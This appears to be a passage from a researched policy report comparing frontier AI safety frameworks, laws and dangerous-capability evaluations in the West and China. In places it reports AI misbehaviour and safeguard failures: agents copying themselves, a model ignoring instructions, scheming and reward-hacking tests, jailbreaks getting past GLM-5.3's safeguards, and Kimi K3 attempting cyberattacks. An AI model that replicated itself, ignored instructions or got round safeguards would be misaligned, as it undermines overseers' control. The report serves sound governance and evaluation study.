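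The EU code covers testing in much more detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must try to avoid underestimating a model or being deceived by it. Their elicitation must match what a realistic attacker could do, which can mean more computing time, better tools or fine-tuning. These requirements matter most for a company such as xAI, whose own framework had no commitment to full elicitation in METR's comparison. xAI accepted this missing part of the template by signing the chapter.

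BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must also give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release. The office can therefore see results that rivals and the public cannot.

The code can also require companies to adopt methods that their competitors develop later. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says that signatories will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If one developer finds a much better way to elicit dangerous abilities, its competitors may have to use a method that is as good. SB 53 is weaker because it requires a company to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" but not to adopt any particular one.

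CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the European chapter could shape expectations worldwide. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate proposal from SB 315, would treat a developer as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. Illinois would then be relying on European rules that drew on the practices of mostly American companies.

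### METR's template for the European code

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model document for companies that had to follow the EU code. It is written in the voice of an imaginary developer, with blanks for a real one to fill in. A key shows which passages come from the EU code, which come from SB 53 and which come from neither. METR put the document in the public domain, so a company can copy it without giving credit.

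The template turns general duties into a testing schedule. The imaginary developer runs lighter tests whenever a model's effective compute doubles, after each stage of later training, and before it gives the model new tools. It runs a full assessment before release and usually repeats it every six months for its most capable models. Doubling is a shorter interval than Anthropic's fourfold increase, but METR lets a company justify its own trigger points.

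METR based an earlier version of its policy template on the code's third draft and offered it in English, French and Chinese, though Chinese developers also have domestic standards to consider. That version names benchmarks a company could use, including Cybench, WMDP, LAB-Bench, RE-Bench and MLE-Bench, so a developer that filled in the blanks would get a set of tests along with the policy. METR warned there that scores on the cyber and biology benchmarks do not clearly translate into a capacity for real-world harm.

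METR says that the November 2025 version of the template is not state of the art, does not reduce risks to acceptable levels, and is not what METR would recommend without the regulations. A company could copy the template to meet the code's formal requirements and still fall short of what METR thinks is safe.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI keeps its legal document separate from its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. The legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary that OpenAI provides under the EU code. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in the United States and another, in Ireland, for compliance in the EU.

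| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers, except for manipulation |
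| Models covered | Does not depend on a legal compute threshold | Those that meet the legal definitions |

The legal document covers smaller disasters and more kinds of danger, but for some of these dangers OpenAI has so far adopted the legal category without a settled way to evaluate it. The company says that its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before release. The document lists nuclear and radiological weapons, but its upper tiers for CBRN describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Most of the tiers for loss of control are also exploratory.

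OpenAI reused its existing methods where it had them. The second biological and chemical tier covers models that give a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, the same baseline as the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The new document therefore partly restates the Preparedness Framework in legal terms.

OpenAI also credits the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies "first introduced by METR". This acknowledgment is better evidence of borrowing than the dates of the early frameworks, but it doesn't settle where OpenAI got the idea in 2023, because the company wrote the acknowledgment almost three years later.

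OpenAI's document also resembles METR's template. Both define cyber risk in nearly the same words and give the same three reasons for skipping a six-monthly review. But METR drew primarily on the EU code for its template, and OpenAI cites the code in its passage about reviews, so OpenAI could have taken the definition and the reasons directly from the code.

### What companies and standards bodies could learn from each other

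International standards are another source for the rules, and SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft with standards that include ISO 31000, on risk management in general, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. Both the frameworks and the standards cover assigning responsibility, comparing risks with criteria, choosing safeguards and making updates.

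The companies are weakest at explaining how much risk their thresholds represent. In aviation, regulators require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies usually describe a dangerous ability without saying how likely it is to cause a disaster or how many people would die. A company's fourth level for biology may therefore represent a very different risk from its fourth level for automated research. Most of the five also say little about whether the responsible staff have enough resources, or how they combine conflicting test results.

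Under ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, a manufacturer may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences between the two devices could create hazards. AI developers also compare new models with ones they have already assessed, but Ziosi and Gealy's team could not tell whether the developers examined the differences as carefully.

The standards have gaps of their own. They rarely specify tests for dangerous abilities, early signs that should prompt a deeper assessment, or testing by outsiders, all of which appear in some company frameworks. ISO reviews its standards only every five years, and a frontier model can be obsolete long before then. A company can cite a standard without fixing either set of problems. For example, OpenAI says ISO 42001 informs its approach, but that standard covers how an organisation runs its processes,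 and risk management is only one part of it.

### Did the laws produce the fuller frameworks?

The basic structure of companies' safety frameworks came before the laws. Six large developers had frameworks by April 2025, three months before the EU published its code. California's own findings confirm that its law made an existing practice compulsory. Companies may have written some of the later frameworks in anticipation of regulation, since drafts of the EU code were already public, but they had also promised in Seoul to produce them.

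The laws changed what some companies wrote. OpenAI says it designed its governance framework to meet them, and the framework covers the same four risks as the code. The clearest sign of the code's influence is the inclusion of harmful manipulation. OpenAI probably would not have added this risk unless the code required it, because it had no settled tests for it and thought monitoring might handle it better.

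The evidence that laws made companies stricter is much weaker. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic gave up its old promise to pause. The law did not prevent this, since it requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law may even discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises less has less to answer for in court.

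Outsiders may see little of a law's effects, as Mistral's case shows. Mistral signed the EU code, but in December 2025 METR still listed it as having no published framework. It may have had an unpublished one by then, because the code asks companies to publish summaries only where necessary.

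## How have these methods entered China, and how were they changed?

Western laws affect Chinese developers only when they offer their models abroad. Within China, safety frameworks spread mainly through Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose researchers cited Anthropic's policy in 2024 and whose director now chairs a national standards group. The researchers adapted what they borrowed to a country where the leading companies give away their models' weights and regulators had built their testing system mainly to catch forbidden content.

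### From a citation to a framework

The earliest clear link is a citation in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), by four researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The paper argues that AI safety should improve at the same rate as AI capability, which would trace a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. It adds two warning lines for models whose capability has run ahead of their safety. The red line marks risks of irreversible catastrophe. The yellow line gives early warning, and a model that crosses it needs more rigorous tests than the basic ones used below it. The researchers wrote that they intended the yellow line to "complement and extend" frameworks such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policies.

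The scheme's red lines came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists had listed five: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Anthropic's policy was therefore only one source for the scheme, and Chinese scientists had helped write another.

In the same month, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association. They promised to red-team their models and be more open about safety. Unlike the signatories in Seoul, they did not have to set capability thresholds. Thirteen companies signed further commitments on AI agents in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

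Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI turned the coloured lines into a full risk-management framework in July 2025. At the same time, the laboratory published test results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which sorted recent models into three zones. A green model can go into routine use, a yellow one needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and a red one should not be developed or deployed further.

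The tests covered seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, scheming, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. All stayed in the green zone for cyberattack and AI research. Most also stayed green for scheming and self-replication, although some reasoning models reached yellow. Most were yellow for persuasion. For biological and chemical weapons, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. Anthropic had used the same reasoning two months earlier when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, but this is poor evidence of copying because "cannot rule out" is a very common phrase in risk assessment.

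These results show that Chinese researchers had adopted the procedures of dangerous-capability evaluation. The coloured zones could affect a release only if a developer agreed to act on them.

A second version of the framework, from July 2026, has red lines for cyberattack, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, which closely match the four main risks in the EU code. Chinese researchers had already tested for persuasion in the month the EU published its code, so they could not have taken the idea from the final text, though drafts were public earlier.

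### Changing the thresholds for open weights

In the Western template, a threshold mostly describes what a model can do. The Shanghai framework combines that ability with the deployment environment (where the model runs and under what controls) and the threat source (who or what might cause the harm). For example, a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous inside a bank that records every request than on a criminal's own computer.

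Western companies also consider attackers. OpenAI, for example, builds an assumption about the attacker into its High threshold for biology, which concerns help to a novice. The Chinese method instead lowers the acceptable level of ability as the surroundings become more dangerous, a difference that matters most for open-weight models.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) set out the consequences of releasing a model's weights. Five of the contributors work at Concordia and three at Z.ai, the Beijing developer of the GLM models. The framework points out that a company can monitor users and close accounts when it runs a model on its own servers, but loses these controls as soon as it publishes the weights, which it can't take back.

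The framework distinguishes four kinds of user:

- **Ordinary users** run the model as they find it, perhaps with a published jailbreak.
- **Skilled developers** can modify it with public tools on a single machine.
- **Professional teams** can retrain it fully and build agents around it.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, data and computing power comparable to a developer's.

A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, so ordinary users can obtain a dangerous version without any skill. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, and should judge it by the most a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning rather than by how it behaves on release.

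The three zones therefore lead to different decisions:

| Zone | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights, if likely modified versions are also acceptably safe |
| Yellow | Check users' identities, filter requests and answers, control where the model runs | Release in stages, limit downloads to approved users, or offer online access while deciding about the weights |
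| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend release; if the weights are already public, rely on defences elsewhere |

Developers would also need to change their tests. The framework recommends simulated tampering, in which testers fine-tune a model for harmful tasks and measure how much its abilities improve. It cites as an example a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers, who adapted an open-weight model for biological and cyber misuse and compared it with other models. The citation shows that a Western testing procedure has entered a Chinese framework. The framework's schedule for repeating tests is less like Western ones. Developers would retest the affected parts after any material change in training data, design, tools or method of release, whereas Anthropic's October 2024 schedule depended on effective compute and elapsed time.

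The framework's preferred safeguard is filtering dangerous material out of the training data. An attacker can undo refusal training with a few harmful examples, but cannot easily use light fine-tuning to teach a model something it never learned. Much of the cited evidence comes from Western researchers, including some at Anthropic. Filtering doesn't stop a user from giving the model the missing information in a prompt.

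Two of the additions could weaken the thresholds. One is that the framework considers societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, so the same model could be acceptable in a well-defended country and unacceptable elsewhere. But people in every country can download the weights on the same day. A developer that accounted for this would have to judge its model by the least prepared country, and the framework does not explain how to do that.

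The other addition is marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already obtain. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter ones for models well below it. This avoids wasting effort on harmless releases, but it also makes a company's caution depend on its rivals, much as Meta's "uniquely enable" test does. Tse and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases.

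The document leaves out loss of control because its contributors found no substantial evidence that publishing model weights increases this risk. Other Chinese frameworks do cover loss of control.

The contributors address their recommendations to developers in general, and Z.ai does not commit in the document to applying the zones to its own releases. GLM-5.3 appears only as an example of staged release. Z.ai promised its own framework when it signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI, and these general recommendations do not fulfil that promise.

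### Filings, standards and state tests

China already had compulsory AI testing before these frameworks appeared. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public generally have to file their services with the Cyberspace Administration. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, specified the tests in 2024. A company needed a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, ranging from subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of intellectual property. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones, so a model that refused everything would fail.

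These tests had exact pass marks, which many Western safety frameworks lack. But they mostly measured what a model was willing to say, not whether it could help someone build a weapon. A refusal to discuss a political subject could count towards a pass in China but as a fault in the United States, where CAISI listed censorship among the risks in its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

TC260 has since widened the official list of dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is separate from the Shanghai one. The committee published the first version in 2024 and the second in September 2025, with more on misuse of open models and loss of control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, says that the Cyberspace Administration guided the project and that the second version could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The framework is not binding. Geopolitechs'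 *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this as a deliberate choice by the regulator, which has not rushed to issue new binding laws and keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates.

Version 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026. Tse and colleagues say TC260 recommended that developers and open-source communities write shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. Such rules could help a careful company that downloads a model, but criminals can ignore them.

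In March 2026, TC260 created a working group for AI safety. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory and one of the four researchers who cited Anthropic's policy in 2024. His appointment gives the laboratory's ideas a direct route into national standards. At the group's first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

However, AI Safety in China lists the committee's priorities for 2026 as application grading, organisations' security maturity, humanlike services, agents, guardrails and data protection. None of these is specifically a test for biological weapons or automated AI research. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reported that by May the working group was discussing 16 proposed national standards with more than 200 organisations.

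Chinese authorities have moved faster on products already in use. When the open-source agent OpenClaw became popular early in 2026, several agencies warned about it, and TC260 drafted guidance on everything from installing it to removing it. AI Safety in China noted that TC260's earlier guidelines for responding to AI emergencies classified incidents by type and severity but did not explicitly address frontier risks.

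The state-backed tests closest to Western ones come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Its AI Safety Benchmark originally covered harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. Version 2.0, released in February 2026, added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for agents and for industries such as energy and finance.

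CAICT has yet to publish results for much of this list. In 2025, it reported only on made-up answers and the security of coding models, a narrower range than in 2024. Its first results for 2026 concerned agents that run on users' devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Content-based testing can miss this problem, because an agent can do damage without writing anything forbidden. CAICT also anonymizes its results, so outsiders can't tell which company has a problem.

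CAICT's staff follow foreign research closely. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that a report by authors from CAICT and other state-linked bodies cited JailbreakRadar, a working paper from researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center. The citation shows knowledge of Western work on jailbreaks, but it does not show that CAICT uses the same tests.

Officials may also rank the dangers differently. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought such a loss unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. President Xi Jinping raised loss of control in a public speech in July 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* called this his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI, but cautioned that he may not have meant what Western alignment researchers mean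 by the term.

### What Chinese developers have done

The clearest sign of a Chinese company acting on a dangerous capability came on 14 August 2026, when Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards.

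Z.ai supported its warning with two American benchmarks. It had previously reported results on one of them, CyberGym, as a measure of performance. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, GLM-5.3 trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

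In April, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to trusted defenders so that they could repair software before attackers had anything similar. Z.ai may have had this example in mind when it also gave defenders early access. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai dropped its restrictions after two weeks, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register to use their models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

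The test results changed when and how Z.ai released the model, so this was adoption in decision. The effect was small because a two-week delay is enough for partners to find and fix some flaws, but not for organisations everywhere to install the fixes. A longer delay would have helped more, but once Z.ai had decided to publish the weights, no delay would have kept them from attackers permanently.

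Z.ai argued that openness helps defenders, and it had some evidence. By its own count, its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. After guardrails stopped American models from helping to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face used the older GLM-5.2.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, took almost the opposite approach in October. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

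Filtering should last longer than a two-week delay because it affects every copy of the model. Moonshot acted before Concordia and Z.ai published their framework, so it did not take the idea from that document, though the underlying research was already public. Under its stated limit, Moonshot could still publish a more dangerous model if a rival released an equally dangerous one first, because that would not extend the frontier.

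Political pressure may have contributed to the decision. A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. Until then, it had allowed developers to publish powerful models, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials considered the danger tolerable.

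DeepSeek and Alibaba have published less that bears on dangerous capabilities. Neither is listed as using any of the nine tests compared earlier for safety, and the Future of Life Institute credited only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing and updating fuller frameworks. DeepSeek's researchers did warn in a 2025 *Nature* article, cited by Tse and colleagues, that better reasoning makes it more practical to misuse a jailbroken model and that later fine-tuning can weaken the model's protections further. In October 2026, AI Safety in China listed a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing its task.

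What each company signed explains little of the difference between Z.ai and its competitors. DeepSeek and Alibaba joined the Alliance's commitments in 2024, while Moonshot changed its training without having published a detailed safety framework. Cyber ability is also the dangerous capability that developers can most easily demonstrate with a public benchmark, and neither Z.ai nor Moonshot announced a comparable restriction for biology.

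### What outsiders found in Chinese models

Outside tests matter more where developers publish little, and they are easier to do when a model's weights are open. Testers can then run the model on their own computers, choose their own settings and modify it without needing permission.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the benchmarks in advance so that it could not choose the tests that made the model look worst. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 matching American models that were about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

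To combine the results, CAISI used a method developed for school examinations, which assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has an even chance when the two are equal. Solving a hard question therefore suggests more ability than solving an easy one. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds of solving any task are more than twelve times as high.

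The gap depended heavily on the kind of test. On a public set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90%, against 96% for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's collection of 285 hacking challenges, it scored an estimated 32%, based on part of the set, against 71% for GPT-5.5. It also did much worse on an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another. DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks that suited its model best, or public questions may have leaked into its training data. A faulty set-up is an unlikely explanation, because CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions.

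The agents in these tests ran on Inspect, the British institute's free software. CAISI's account thus documents one government using another's testing tools on a third country's model.

In July, the two institutes jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's set of 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. They also used The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours.

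| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks out of ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7, for the best two |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model took full control | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best American models, but it completed the whole attack once. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-run company.

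The institutes had tested the American models with safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. They didn't need to turn off Kimi K3's safeguards, which did not stop it from attempting any of the cyberattacks in the tests. Comparing ability alone would therefore understate the danger from the Chinese model, because the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on.

Separately, the UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro that month on its own short cyber tasks, which had four difficulty levels, and on simulated networks. It chose them because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at the time.

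GLM-5.3 has attracted the most scrutiny since its release. Irregular, which also works for OpenAI and Anthropic, tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Counting one success in repeated attempts is a generous standard, but an attacker may need only one. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

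Anthropic's researchers focused on GLM-5.3's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed these safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous. But the British and American institutes reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, so rivals are not the only ones to have found weak safeguards in a Chinese model.

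Japan's AI safety institute also tested GLM-5.3 and published its results on 30 October. It found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported. By then, testers in at least three countries had examined the model with different tasks, and all had found strong cyber ability. Their agreement is more convincing than any one tester's score.

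Chinese evaluators also compare Chinese and American models. Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. It produces a risk index for each of cyberattack, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. The first results showed that all four indices had risen sharply over the previous year. In the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. AI Safety in China reported that after Concordia released a new version in July, the indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

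An index is useful for tracking a trend, but a new version can change both the measurements and the models, so some of the July increase may not reflect greater danger. Concordia deserves the same scrutiny as Western evaluators because it rates developers and has written a framework with one of them.

### Traffic in the other direction

The best-known Chinese safety test concerns self-replication. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that agents built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 could make working copies of themselves. The Llama agent succeeded in half of its trials and the Qwen agent in nine out of ten. Shanghai AI Laboratory included self-replication in its own tests the following year.

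There is little sign that Western developers adopted the Fudan procedure. METR was already working on autonomous replication in 2023, so a later Western test of it need not have come from China. The Fudan result may have drawn more attention to the danger without spreading the method.

Collaboration between researchers is firmer evidence of exchange. Duan Yawen, who manages Concordia's safety research, co-wrote the 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index. Stephen Casper, a US-based researcher on open-weight safety, commented on the framework by Concordia and Z.ai and organised a workshop on the subject with Concordia in Paris. Chinese researchers therefore help shape some Western reference works, although no Western developer's safety framework cites a Chinese source in the way the Shanghai paper cites Anthropic.

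### Could rivals recognise each other's tests?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether closer cooperation would advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It identifies two areas that may be suitable for joint work: shared protocols, and ways to verify that a country is keeping an agreement.

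Their distinction fits later events well. Two countries can agree on how to report an evaluation without exchanging its contents. A set of questions about making a pathogen, or an environment that trains a model to attack networks, could help the other side's weapons programme. China's proposed export controls would also make some cyber tools harder to share. But the safest things to exchange reveal the least about whether a particular model is dangerous.

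At the first meeting of TC260's working group in March 2026, Zhou Bowen suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results. A company could then avoid repeating the same test in each market, and a government would learn about dangers found elsewhere.

Recognition would require more agreement than exists now. DeepSeek and CAISI reached different conclusions about the same model because they used different benchmarks. Even the allied institutes found in their first joint exercise that small differences in method could change the results. CAICT's anonymous scores would be of little use to a foreign regulator, who would need to know which model passed and how the testers had tried to bring out its abilities.

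Neither country has an obvious partner for the arrangement. China is outside the international network of testing institutes. Its China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is the country's self-described counterpart to the Western institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and TC260 each do some of the work that CAISI or the British institute does. According to Fudan University (2026), the May 2026 summit between Xi and President Trump helped to bring AI into the two governments' strategic dialogue. That dialogue gives officials a place to settle which institutions would work with each other.

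Both sides could start modestly by running an agreed set of harmless tasks on the same open-weight model, with the same software and number of attempts, and comparing the answers. They could already do this with Chinese open-weight models without either government revealing a secret. American companies' strongest models would be harder to include. CAISI can download GLM-5.3 and remove its safeguards, but a Chinese institute would need the developer's agreement to examine a closed American model in the same way.

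## Do developers act on the methods they adopt?

A government that recognised another country's test results would be trusting developers to act on them. Outsiders can only partly check whether developers do, and they can start with companies' public promises.

### Who kept the Seoul promise

Compliance with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments is easy to check because they had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. Signatories also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out the commitments, according to the law firm Freshfields. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their first frameworks before they signed, so they did not have to publish anything new to meet the deadline. Several others published theirs in the days around the summit.

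xAI was late to finalize its safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it released the final version only in August 2025, without the specific capability thresholds in its earlier draft. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack. It published no model card for Grok 4, although it had promised to share its evaluation results. The draft was not binding, but xAI's removal of the thresholds just after Grok 4 exceeded them invites suspicion.

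By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that signed the commitments had published frameworks for their frontier models. Z.ai and Mistral were among the original sixteen signatories and had almost nine months to write one. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published one either, but they never signed the commitments.

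METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks. Stelling and colleagues assessed how well the twelve companies defined the amount of risk they would tolerate, and all scored below 25%. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

The signatories promised to halt unsafe models even if their rivals were careless. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of the companies that met the deadline have therefore moved away from the commitment they signed.

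### How good the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues carried out their study at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A company scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, two more checked it for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

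The Future of Life Institute gives letter grades instead. It sent evidence on nine companies to a panel of seven experts. Each expert graded the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute then averaged their grades.

| Developer | Overall framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Safety framework grade, Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
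| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F |
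| Mistral | No framework | F |

The median score was 18%, and no company reached 50% in any of the four groups. The low scores partly reflect the standard that Stelling and colleagues chose. Airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop their practices, and the team set out to measure how far AI companies still fall short of them.

Stelling and colleagues also estimated how much a company could gain just by copying its peers. They took the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combined these into a "peer ceiling" of 54%, three times the median. The ceiling can exceed every company's own score when companies are strong in different areas. For example, if one company scores 90% on security and zero on governance, and another does the reverse, each averages 45%, but a third company that copied the stronger area of each would score 90%.

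Companies have copied the idea of a framework much more readily than they have copied each other's best provisions, although much of what they could copy is already public. Amazon describes its security measures in nearly three pages and names specific encryption standards, while xAI and Naver score zero for theirs. G42 has a formal risk committee, which most of the other companies lack. Governance has the highest ceiling, at 75%, but the median is 20%, which is the largest gap in any category.

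Some gaps would remain even if the companies copied one another. None of the twelve scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk it had not already listed, and all of them scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge several reasons to treat the scores with caution. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The team scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company later rewrote. The team also could not tell whether the commitments it scored would work, so a company could score well even if its threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

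The choice of evidence can change the ranking too. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind because its framework has more detailed commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". But on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than frameworks, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%.

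The Future of Life Institute had its own reviewers assign the grades, but it used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, so the grades do not independently confirm the SaferAI study. The reviewers' discretion is clearest in the lowest grades. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- without having published a framework. The institute attributes these grades largely to Chinese regulation, but DeepSeek, which is subject to the same regulation, received an F.

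The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh overall in the first edition whose survey it did not answer, so part of its fall may reflect missing information rather than worse practice.

### When a test result changed a release

How a company releases its models is better evidence of whether it acts on its evaluations than any grade, especially when it treats two models differently. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its level-three safeguards and, on the same day, the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under level two. The test results explain that difference better than a general wish to look careful does.

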